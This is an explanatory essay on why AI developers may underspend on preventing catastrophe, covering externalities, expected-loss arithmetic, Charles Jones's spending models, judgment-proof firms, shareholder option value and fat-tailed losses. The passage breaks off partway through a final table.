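# Externalities, tail risk and the economic underpricing of AI catastrophe

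## How a company decides what to spend on preventing a disaster

The economic underpricing of AI catastrophe is the claim that the companies building the most capable AI systems have too little private reason to prevent the worst accidents those systems could cause. A developer, meaning a company that trains and sells such systems, puts money, computing power and staff time into safety and accepts delays, which together make up its safety spending. This spending lowers the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a harm larger than the value of the company that caused it, up to and including human extinction. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who have no stake in the developer. Some of it would exceed anything the developer could pay, and some might come after the period its managers and investors plan for.

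No AI catastrophe has happened, so the argument relies mainly on formal models and on what economists have observed in other industries. The economics is ordinary and can be introduced with the example of a house fire.

### Expected loss and the last dollar

The yearly chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, according to *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh at the University of Tasmania. If a fire would destroy a $600,000 house, the owner's expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is $2,000 a year. This is an average over many houses or many years, and the owner can use it to judge how much to spend on precautions. A sprinkler system that halved the chance of fire would reduce the expected loss by $1,000 a year, so it is worth buying at $400 a year but not at $1,500.

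Most precautions come in degrees, so an owner has to decide how much to spend on them. Economists call the cost of one more unit its marginal cost, and the gain from that unit its marginal benefit. If the unit is a dollar of safety spending, the marginal cost is $1 and the marginal benefit is the expected loss that the dollar removes. A sensible owner first buys the precautions that remove the most expected loss per dollar, so the marginal benefit falls as spending rises. The owner should keep spending until the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss. Stopping earlier means forgoing precautions that would have saved more than they cost, while spending beyond that point costs more than it saves. The owner knowingly accepts the risk that remains.

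Now suppose that the fire would also destroy the two houses next door, each worth the same, and that nobody can make the owner pay for them. The expected loss to all three households is then $6,000 a year, so halving the chance of fire is worth $3,000 a year to them together, but still only $1,000 to the owner. If sprinklers cost $1,500, the owner won't buy them, and the households as a group are worse off even though the owner calculated correctly. The owner applied the rule to the private loss, which is what the fire would cost the person deciding. Applying it to the social loss, which is what the fire would cost everyone, including the owner, would have justified buying the sprinklers.

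Formal work on AI uses the same substitution. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm deciding how widely to deploy an AI system and how much to spend on defending it against attack. It then gives the same choice to a "social planner", economists' term for an imaginary decision-maker who counts everybody's losses. The planner's problem is the same as the firm's, except that the loss term is multiplied by 1 + e, where e is the harm to others that comes with each dollar of harm to the firm. The planner never deploys more than the firm does, and in some cases would not deploy at all where the firm would. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) makes a similar comparison for investment in AI capacity. Each investor takes the common level of risk as given, while a planner accounts for how extra capacity changes that risk and so sees less benefit in expanding.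 Both results are derived from models, and the size of e for a real developer is an empirical question.

If a firm had to pay for all the harm it did, e would be zero and the two losses would coincide. The firm would then take the full cost of the harm into account, which economists call internalising the harm. Steven Shavell, an economist of law at Harvard, gives two reasons for wanting this in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability Given the Limited Ability of Corporations*. A firm that must pay damages equal to the harm will in principle take appropriate care. Its prices will also tend to reflect the full social cost of its products, so customers who would not buy them at that cost stop buying them. The word "underpriced" comes from this effect on prices, although the concern with AI is more about what developers spend on safety than about what customers pay.

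### A developer worth $1 trillion

To see the size of the problem, suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. That figure is realistic. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and restricted stock, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

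Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, including the $1 trillion that the developer's owners would lose. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the probability is 1%. If it spends x billion dollars, the probability falls to

1% × e^(−x/5)

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. Each further $5 billion therefore cuts the remaining risk to about 37% of what it was, and each further $3.5 billion halves it. The early billions do the most good.

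With no safety spending, society's expected loss is 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion. With x billion of spending, the total that society wants to keep as low as possible, in billions of dollars, is

x + 200 × e^(−x/5)

The spending itself belongs in this sum, because engineers and computers at work on safety are not producing anything else. One more dollar of spending adds a dollar to the first term and takes 40 × e^(−x/5) dollars off the second. At the best level of spending these are equal, so e^(x/5) = 40 and

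x = 5 × ln 40 ≈ 18.4

where ln is the natural logarithm. Society's best choice is to spend about $18.4 billion. The risk that remains is 1% divided by 40, which is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

| Safety spending ($ billion) | Remaining risk | Expected social loss ($ billion) | Expected loss that the next dollar removes | Spending plus expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 200 | $40.00 | 200 |
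| 5 | 0.37% | 73.6 | $14.72 | 78.6 |
| 10 | 0.14% | 27.1 | $5.41 | 37.1 |
| 15 | 0.050% | 10.0 | $1.99 | 25.0 |
| 18.4 | 0.025% | 5.0 | $1.00 | 23.4 |
| 25 | 0.007% | 1.3 | $0.27 | 26.3 |

Raising spending from $18.4 billion to $25 billion would cost another $6.6 billion and reduce the expected loss by only about $3.7 billion. A developer that followed the same rule but counted only the $1 trillion its owners could lose would stop at about $3.5 billion.

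All these numbers are illustrative, and the best level of spending depends much more on the curve than on the cost of the catastrophe. Doubling that cost to $40 trillion raises the best level of spending only to $21.9 billion, because on this curve another $3.5 billion halves the risk again. If the cost stayed at $20 trillion but it took $50 billion instead of $5 billion to cut the risk to 37% of its starting level, the best level of spending would be $69.3 billion and the remaining risk would be 0.25%, ten times as high as in the original example. Nobody knows what the true curve looks like. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice.

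The example also uses a modest figure for the harm. Spread over the world's 8 billion people, $20 trillion comes to $2,500 each, which would be a terrible disaster but one humanity would survive. Economists can put deaths on the same scale by looking at what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Someone who would pay $5,000 to escape a 1-in-1,000 chance of death implicitly values a life at $5 million for this purpose. Leigh reports that the economist Charles Jones used such values in 2025 to ask what society should spend on reducing the existential risk from AI. Some versions of Jones's model justified spending 1% of GDP each year with no weight on future generations, and his main version justified more than 8%.

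The marginal rule is harder to justify for extinction. It averages good and bad outcomes, which makes sense when people can rebuild after a loss and learn from it, but extinction allows neither. It also needs a probability, which nobody can estimate from past records for an unprecedented event. Leigh concedes both points but keeps cost-benefit analysis, arguing that there would otherwise be no disciplined way to reckon with the loss. That seems right for comparing two decision-makers who use the same rule, which is the purpose here. For anyone who would pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss, as people do when they buy insurance, $18.4 billion is a minimum. The example also ignores timing. It counts a loss in full whenever it occurs, although companies discount losses that are years away.

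### What "underpriced" means

A developer underprices a catastrophe when it counts the harm at less than its social cost, even if it doesn't leave the harm out entirely. In the example, the developer counts the harm as $1 trillion instead of $20 trillion.

A company that offers shares to the American public must list what could hurt shareholders' investment. For Anthropic's share sale, that list took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation and reputational harm and "could adversely affect our business". That damage to the business is the private loss. Because a prospectus is written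 for shareholders, its wording isn't evidence that Anthropic's managers ignore everyone else's losses. But those losses affect the value of a share only to the extent that they also hurt the company.

Some of the losses a company imposes on others do come back to it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how this happens: customers who can judge safety pay less for an unsafe product, accidents damage a company's reputation, and victims sue or governments regulate. They argue that AI companies face the same incentives as other companies, though apparently in a weaker form. Developers can therefore have substantial selfish reasons to be safe and still underprice a disaster, because they would bear only part of the losses.

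The claim that AI catastrophe is underpriced does not depend on catastrophe being likely. The developer in the example counts a twentieth of the harm whether the probability is 10% or one in a million. Many people in the field do give high estimates. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median answer for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

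How much the gap matters depends on the probability of catastrophe. If the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level of safety spending for society falls from $18.4 billion to $6.9 billion. Below 0.025%, it falls to zero, because even the first dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. Someone who thinks the risk is that low can accept the economic case that it is underpriced and still, on these numbers, see no reason to spend more. A catastrophe could also be likely but fully priced, if a developer rich enough to pay for all the harm went ahead because it expected even larger gains.

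A developer can underspend on prevention without being careless. A careless developer misjudges its own risk or neglects precautions that would save its owners money, which gives them reason to replace the managers. The developer in the example studies the risk and spends up to the point where the last dollar saves its owners a dollar, which is still well short of what society would choose. Real developers may well do better, though the arithmetic cannot show how much. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, call the purely profit-driven company an abstraction, because companies consist of people who care what their products do to others. They use the abstraction anyway, as a kind of worst case, and warn that treating companies as mere profit-seekers can help to make them so.

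Several mechanisms could cause such a gap. The harm can fall on people who have no dealings with the developer, and it can exceed everything the developer owns. Too many people are at risk for them all to negotiate with the developer. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good that protects people whether or not they paid for it, and rivals can use published safety research for free. A developer that slows down may lose customers to one that does not. Outsiders cannot easily check the size of the risk, and insiders may discount a disaster that has never happened or a loss beyond their planning horizon.

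This argument is now mainstream. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, lists market failures among four kinds of challenge in managing AI risk (Bengio et al., 2026). It says that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the socially optimal level of risk mitigation, especially when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In such cases, the cost of developing a product differs from its total cost to society. The report's example is AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent, where the victims bear the psychological and social costs. That harm is grave but far smaller than a catastrophe, so the example supports the general mechanism without showing how wide the gap would be for a catastrophe. The report also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily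 adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence so far on how well these work in the long run.

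## Unpriced harms to third parties, and unpriced benefits

The neighbours in the house-fire example suffer a negative externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that the price leaves out. Arthur Cecil Pigou, a Cambridge economist, gave the idea its classic form in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920, though the word came later. In one of his examples, sparks from steam engines damaged the woods beside a railway. If the railway did not compensate the owners, it did not bear the cost of the burnt timber, so it had reason to run more trains and take less care over sparks than if it had owned the woods. Pigou's usual remedy was a tax that would make the company bear that cost.

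Pigou also described unpriced benefits, which economists call positive externalities. Ships that pass a lighthouse benefit from it without paying, and an invention can help people who never deal with the inventor. Companies supply too few such benefits because they cannot charge for them. Advanced AI may produce both unpriced harms and unpriced benefits on a very large scale, so the claim that catastrophe is underpriced must still hold when the benefits are counted.

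### Who bears the harm

Askell and colleagues made an early version of this argument about AI, starting with an example from the car industry. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Drivers who hear of such a fault can pay less for the car or buy a different one, so the danger to them affects Volkswagen's sales. The fault could also hurt pedestrians, but they aren't buying the car, so they can't influence Volkswagen in this way.

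The people AI puts at risk are often neither its developers nor its buyers. Courts buy software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but a biased estimate harms the defendant. The people who lose their jobs to automation may not be the ones who gain from it. The largest case that Askell and colleagues mention is a system that is built into critical infrastructure despite a faulty reward function, the formula that defines success during training. If it failed, it could hurt a large part of society that had bought nothing from the developer.

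Harm to an outsider enters a developer's accounts only if the outsider can make the developer pay, by suing or by persuading a government to act. People in the developer's own country can at least try both. People in other countries, who make up about 96% of the world's population if the developer is American, may have governments with no power over it. People not yet born cannot sue, vote or bargain, so Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in protecting them. Some harms are also too diffuse to trace. If AI reduces people's trust in what they read online, it will be hard to show which company was responsible.

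Companies with good intentions still face this problem. Microsoft asked governments in 2018 to regulate facial recognition, a technology it sells. Askell and colleagues explain that a company may want to build safeguards against abuse but find that they cost more than they bring in if nobody can hold it liable for the abuse.

None of this shows how large the missing cost is. For most harms from AI, estimating it would require data that nobody has. The cost of extinction risk is easier to estimate in one respect, because it is clear who would be affected and economists already have a method for pricing small risks of death.

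### What a 1% risk is worth

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for small reductions in risk. American government agencies use a value of about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans roughly $6 billion a year and prevent about 5,000 deaths. That works out to $1.2 million per life saved, far below the agencies' figure.

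Stanford economist Charles Jones, whose estimates Leigh cites, starts from this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that a person who values their life at $10 million would pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's average US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next 20 years and the money removes the whole risk, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP each year.

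Multiplying that sum by about 340 million Americans gives $34 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion that faced the same 1% risk would count an expected loss of $10 billion to its owners, 3,400 times smaller. The $34 trillion also excludes everyone abroad or not yet born.

The $100,000 figure warrants some caution. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from very small risks, where the payment barely affects a household's budget. People would probably pay less per unit of risk as the bill rose, and this payment is larger than a year's income. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's work, objects that some charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times more cheaply. That is a good reason for a donor to hesitate before giving to AI safety, but it applies equally to airbags and does not show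 that Americans spend enough on protecting themselves.

### Jones's spending model

Knowing what the risk costs does not settle how much to spend, since the spending may not work. Jones's model therefore has a person divide their income between consumption now and lowering a one-off risk of extinction. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the marginal rule from the house-fire example becomes

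s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. He uses 1% for the risk. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption per person, which is about $56,000, giving roughly 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

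The fuller version replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. The starting risk is again 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones put it in slides from August 2025. The danger arrives after ten years. With these baseline figures, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. Halving either the starting risk or the value of life lowers the optimal share to 8.3%. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present population instead raises it to 29.5%.

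Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

A zero means that even the first dollar on safety would be better spent on something else. In the baseline, the first dollar buys about $3 of benefit by Jones's approximation, so optimal spending falls to zero if spending becomes five times less valuable. This happens if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if the starting risk is 0.1%. Some of the zeros therefore come from runs where AI is nearly harmless, and others from runs where it is dangerous but money does not help. The one-third share also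 depends on the ranges Jones chose for risk and effectiveness, which all include or come close to zero. When he let the starting risk run up to 10%, the zeros fell to 12.8% of runs and average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP.

In the abstract of the published version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give the baseline as around 16% in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

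These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life they are based on. In the March 2025 draft, Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk, so society would pay about four times what it gained. The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones measures spending against ten years of income and the value of life against one, which makes the benefit look ten times too large relative to the cost.

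With both in the same units, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns less than 50 cents, and the best level of spending is zero. Spending is worthwhile only once the starting risk passes about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two medians in the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the best level is about 8% of GDP a year. The 1.8% from the simpler formula needs the same correction, because it makes sense as a share of one year's GDP but is only 0.18% a year when spread over ten years. The simulations also use the uncorrected units, so the finding that two-thirds of runs justify spending 1% of GDP or more deserves little weight until someone reruns them.

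The $10 million figure still holds despite this, and one can use it without a curve. If a 1% risk is worth $34 trillion to Americans, then each hundredth of a percentage point is worth $340 billion. In slides, Jones describes spending about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify. Over ten years that comes to $1 trillion, which would be worth the money if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,400. On Jones's baseline curve, it would lower the risk by only about a third of that. On the equally hypothetical curve in the $1 trillion developer example, spending was far more effective, and $5 billion removed 63% of the risk.

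Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, the research arm of one of the companies concerned, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a notice from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Platypus Economics notes that he wrote his papers on AI risk before the move.

### Current spending on safety

Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now". Gilson puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Global spending on AI safety is much less certain. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) gives just over $100 million for 2024. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) That figure is second-hand, from a pseudonymous post written with AI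 help, and should count as a rough guess. A full total would include the staff time and computing power that developers devote to safety and the delays they accept for it, but these are hard to separate from ordinary product work. For example, training a model to follow instructions could count as a safety measure or a product feature.

Even if true spending were $10 billion, a hundred times the guess, it would be about a thirtieth of 1% of American GDP, still far below Jones's percentages. But given the problem with those percentages, the gap alone does not prove underspending. The break-even test is more useful. Spending of $100 million pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 34 million, and spending of $10 billion if it lowers it by 1 in 340,000. Someone who thinks the risk is real and that safety research does any good at all will find the first condition easy to accept,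 but accepting it does not establish whether another $300 billion would be worth spending.

Jones writes that there are "clearly huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs". He thinks that without intervention the result is almost certainly Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement could make someone better off and nobody worse off. His model doesn't test that claim, because it has no developers in it. It describes how much a society should spend on AI safety if it could decide as one person. That society is a single country, so the model leaves out harm to foreigners. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* includes them, giving their lives the small weight implied by the foreign aid that countries already provide. This roughly doubles the best level of spending in Jones's model.

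### Benefits that innovators cannot charge for

The strongest objection to this argument is that it counts unpriced harms but not unpriced benefits. A company that invents something useful usually keeps a small part of its value, and the rest goes to customers and imitators. Economists call the part it keeps appropriability. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated it for American nonfarm business over the whole postwar period. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports his finding that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total surplus, which is the gain from an innovation minus its cost.

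That figure combines a low starting share with profits that fade. Nordhaus estimates that innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and then competition erodes it. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society for ever. At a discount rate of 5%, which marks down each future year by a further 5%, the whole stream is worth $2,000 today. The innovator starts with $7 a year, and if that income shrinks by 11% a year, it is worth only about $44 today, or 2.2% of the total. (The 5% and 11% are illustrative.)

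AI may be different, since 2.2% is an average across many industries and several decades. Investors have hoped for more in the past. Nordhaus calculated that if the new technology companies of the late 1990s had kept 90% of the value they created, their worth would have risen by about $6 trillion. Their actual rise between 1995 and 2000 was close to that, but his long-run estimate gives little reason to think they could keep anything like 90%.

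If developers keep only a few per cent of the benefits, they may build less AI than would be best for society, or build it too slowly. One could reasonably argue that the neglected benefits outweigh the neglected harms, and that governments should subsidise AI developers before considering taxing them. The strength of that argument depends on how much risk the benefits would justify.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as people use it, but carries a 1% risk of extinction with each year of use. Everyone shares both the growth and the danger. People should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Americans start at about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption in the paper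 is around $40,000. This ratio rises as people grow richer and have more to lose, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches 10.

How quickly it gets there depends on how much people still gain from extra consumption once they are rich, which economists describe with a number usually written γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every 10% rise in consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that even infinite consumption could not lift wellbeing past a ceiling.

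| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the growth rate divided by the risk falls to 5, which is below 6, and the best choice for every value of γ in the table is not to use the AI at all. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and the exercise is useful because it shows how sharply the answers change with the risk.

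The case for accepting risk is stronger if AI also lengthens lives. Extra consumption is worth less and less to people who already have plenty, but extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way, and they directly offset the years that extinction would take. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer or heart disease has reason to accept some risk from an AI that could cure both. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* summarises results showing that if AI halved death rates, the risk people should accept would rise from 4% to 25% or more. This holds even when people care a great deal about the distant future.

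The article also quotes Jones's worry that entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person and so may be more willing to take such gambles. People in poor countries might also accept more risk than rich Americans, because extra income would do more for them. But everyone else is exposed to whatever level of risk a developer chooses, which creates an externality.

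### How much AI to build, and how safe to make it

*The A.I. Dilemma* considers whether to develop AI, given its benefits and dangers. The spending model, which Jones describes as complementary, assumes that somebody will develop AI and addresses how much to invest in making it safer. The objection from unpriced benefits is strongest on the question of whether to develop AI.

In the earlier example, a catastrophe would cost society $20 trillion and the developer's owners $1 trillion. If a new system would bring society $1 trillion of benefits and cost $30 billion to build before any safety spending, a developer that keeps 2.2% of the benefits would receive $22 billion and would not build it. Society would lose a net gain of more than $900 billion, after allowing for the best level of safety spending and the risk that remains. In this case the unpriced benefits outweigh the unpriced harms,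 and a subsidy might be a good idea.

If the developer instead keeps 5% of the benefits, or $50 billion, it builds the system and spends $3.5 billion on safety, the amount that is best for its owners. The remaining risk is 0.5%, which gives society an expected loss of $100 billion. Another $14.9 billion of safety spending would have cut that loss by $95 billion. The $1 trillion of benefits doesn't affect whether this extra spending is worthwhile, because society receives it at either level of safety. A developer can therefore build too little AI and also spend too little on making it safe.

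Large benefits from AI may even strengthen the case for safety, because people have more to lose if extinction would also end a future of cured diseases and rapid growth. Jones makes this point about his spending model, in which faster growth from AI would raise the value of the years that safety spending protects.

The distinction also matters for Pigou's tax. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI systems, and use the revenue to fund safety research. Such a tax would raise the cost of careful and careless AI alike, so by itself it would reduce the amount of AI, even though the unpriced benefits might justify more. Only the research it funded would make a given system safer. A tax on the danger itself would be closer to Pigou's idea, but a government would first have to measure the danger.

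The two choices cannot always be separated. Some safety measures make a product less useful. A speed limit on self-driving cars, for example, makes them safer but slower. Many measures also take time. Askell and colleagues say that responsible development requires testing, research into social effects and a willingness to postpone a release, among other things. Delays deprive the public of the product's benefits in the meantime, including those nobody pays for.

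About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve death rates, delaying it by a year would lead to around 30 million deaths it could have prevented, or roughly 0.4% of the 8 billion people now alive. By this rough calculation, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.4 percentage points to save more of those people, on average, than it lost. The threshold is lower if one counts years of life, since disease mostly kills the old and extinction would kill everyone, and lower still if future generations matter. Counting lost economic growth raises it. If AI would do much less for medicine, a far smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

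Formal work on delay gives no settled answer either. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that extends Jones's model to pausing AI, was corrected in August 2025 because the original code had missed the true optimum. The corrected version recommends a pause in some cases. So unpriced benefits weaken the argument for safety measures that work mainly by slowing everything down. They leave it largely intact for measures that require money, staff or computing power, because the public loses little from delay and the developer still counts only its own share of the harm.

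## Losses larger than the company that causes them

Even if a law let every victim of an AI accident sue the developer, including people abroad, the developer could pay only what it had. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they cannot pay court-ordered damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because they cannot lose more than they have.

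A company can cause more damage than it can pay for. Superfund, the American law on toxic sites, lets the Environmental Protection Agency make polluters pay for the clean-up. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims, according to Akey and Appel (2020) in *The Limits of Limited Liability*.

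### Care up to the value of the company

In Shavell's model, a company chooses its level of care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, but each further unit of care reduces it by less. An accident causes harm h, which is larger than the company's assets, y. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x) × h. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. A company concerned only with its average result then minimises x + p(x) × y instead, as though the harm could never exceed its assets.

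For the developer in the earlier example, y is $1 trillion and h is $20 trillion. With no safety spending, a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected private loss of $10 billion. The developer therefore minimises, in billions of dollars,

x + 10 × e^(−x/5)

Setting marginal cost equal to marginal benefit, as before, gives e^(x/5) = 2, so

x = 5 × ln 2 ≈ 3.5

The developer spends about $3.5 billion on safety, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The best level of spending for society is $18.4 billion, which would cut the risk to 0.025%. The developer accepts 20 times that risk because it bears only a twentieth of the social loss, and on this curve everyone stops spending when the remaining risk multiplied by their own loss equals $5 billion. Safety spending and expected harm together cost society $103.5 billion at the developer's level of spending, compared with $23.4 billion at the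 best level.

The same calculation gives an answer for developers of other sizes that build equally dangerous systems.

| What the developer can lose | Safety spending ($ billion) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion or less | 0 | 1% |
| $1 trillion | 3.5 | 0.5% |
| $2 trillion | 6.9 | 0.25% |
| $5 trillion | 11.5 | 0.1% |
| $20 trillion | 18.4 | 0.025% |

Shavell proves that companies with few enough assets take no care at all, and that above that point they take more care the more assets they have. He also shows that a judgment-proof company, one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, may take up an activity it should have avoided. His example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

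Making the developer liable may not help at all. If the catastrophe destroys the company, courts have nothing to take, and a claim for the other $19 trillion does not change what the developer spends. Liability does more when an accident hurts other people but the company survives.

Under the other main legal rule, negligence, a company pays damages only if it took less than due care. Shavell finds that this rule gives judgment-proof companies a stronger incentive to be careful, because a company that takes due care pays no damages. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when precautions cost money, as most of a developer's do. Neither rule would give the developer in the example enough incentive to be careful. Suppose damages were its only possible loss and the courts set due care at $18.4 billion in safety spending. The developer would still choose to take less than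 due care, because $3.5 billion in safety spending and $5 billion in expected damages would cost it only $8.5 billion.

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that they would never have had to bear. For a $1 trillion developer insuring itself against $20 trillion of damages, the proportion would be 95%, and no insurer could pay such a claim anyway. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two legal requirements that can make companies more careful but can also shut out some that ought to operate.

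### Shareholders and rescues

Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors cannot take their other property. If a company has assets worth V and owes D, including any damages, its owners keep V − D when that is positive and get nothing otherwise. Their shares therefore pay out like a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. The owners can in effect buy the company's assets by paying D, and they choose not to if the assets are worth less than D.

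Options become more valuable when the outcome is more uncertain. Suppose a company has assets of $100 billion, owes $90 billion and can bet $50 billion on a coin toss. Without the bet, the owners have $10 billion. With it, they have either $60 billion or nothing, which averages $30 billion. The bet creates no value, so the owners' $20 billion gain comes from the creditors, whose expected repayment falls from $90 billion to $70 billion.

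The owners of a healthy developer bear the full cost of any ordinary setback. They escape only the part of a loss that exceeds the company's value. Suppose the $1 trillion developer can release a cautious product that earns $50 billion for certain, or a bolder one that has a 99% chance of earning $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing the $20 trillion catastrophe. The owners prefer the bolder product because its expected value to them is $99 billion − $10 billion = $89 billion. When everyone's losses are included, its expected value is $99 billion − $200 billion = −$101 billion, unless the public gets very large benefits from it.

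Lenders can protect themselves against such gambles by charging more interest or restricting what a borrower may do. The potential victims of a catastrophe are also creditors, in a sense, but they never agreed to lend and have no contract in which to set terms.

Whether real companies gamble in this way is disputed, and Akey and Appel cite studies on both sides. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, found that companies facing new liability risks tended to buy unrelated businesses with healthy cash flows, which spreads risk instead of raising it. One explanation is that managers, whose jobs and reputations are tied to a single company, may be more cautious than its shareholders would like.

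An expected government rescue lowers the private loss further. If the developer's owners think there is a 50% chance that a government would preserve the whole value of their shares, they expect a catastrophe to cost them $500 billion instead of $1 trillion. On the curve in the example, that is just low enough for them to spend nothing on safety. A 20% chance of rescue would reduce spending from $3.5 billion to about $2.4 billion.

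Shareholders rarely do that well in a rescue. When the American government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company. Lenders usually do better, and lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to charge a risky developer higher interest. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. After a catastrophe on the scale of the example, a government would have little reason to protect the owners of the company responsible. A rescue is easier to imagine after a smaller disaster, if hospitals and banks could no longer do without the developer's systems.

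### Fat tails

So far this section has assumed a catastrophe of a single size. Real accidents range from trivial to enormous, and a developer could pay for most of them in full if the law required it. How much of the expected loss it could not pay for depends on how common the largest accidents are.

Economists often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution. For accidents that cost at least some minimum m, the probability that the loss exceeds a larger amount L is

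(m/L)^α

where the exponent α (alpha) measures how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 2, a loss ten times larger is 100 times less likely. When α is close to 1, it is only about ten times less likely, and the distribution has a fat tail, which means that very large events are rare but account for much of the expected loss.

If α is above 1, the average loss per accident is α × m/(α − 1). The average amount above a cap W, which here is the most the developer can lose, is m^α × W^(1−α)/(α − 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the expected loss that lies above the cap:

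(1/α) × (m/W)^(α−1)

With m at $1 billion, the results for a developer worth $1 trillion and for a start-up worth $10 billion are as follows.

| α | Chance that an accident exceeds $1 trillion | Share of expected loss above $1 trillion | Share of expected loss above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 46% | 72% |
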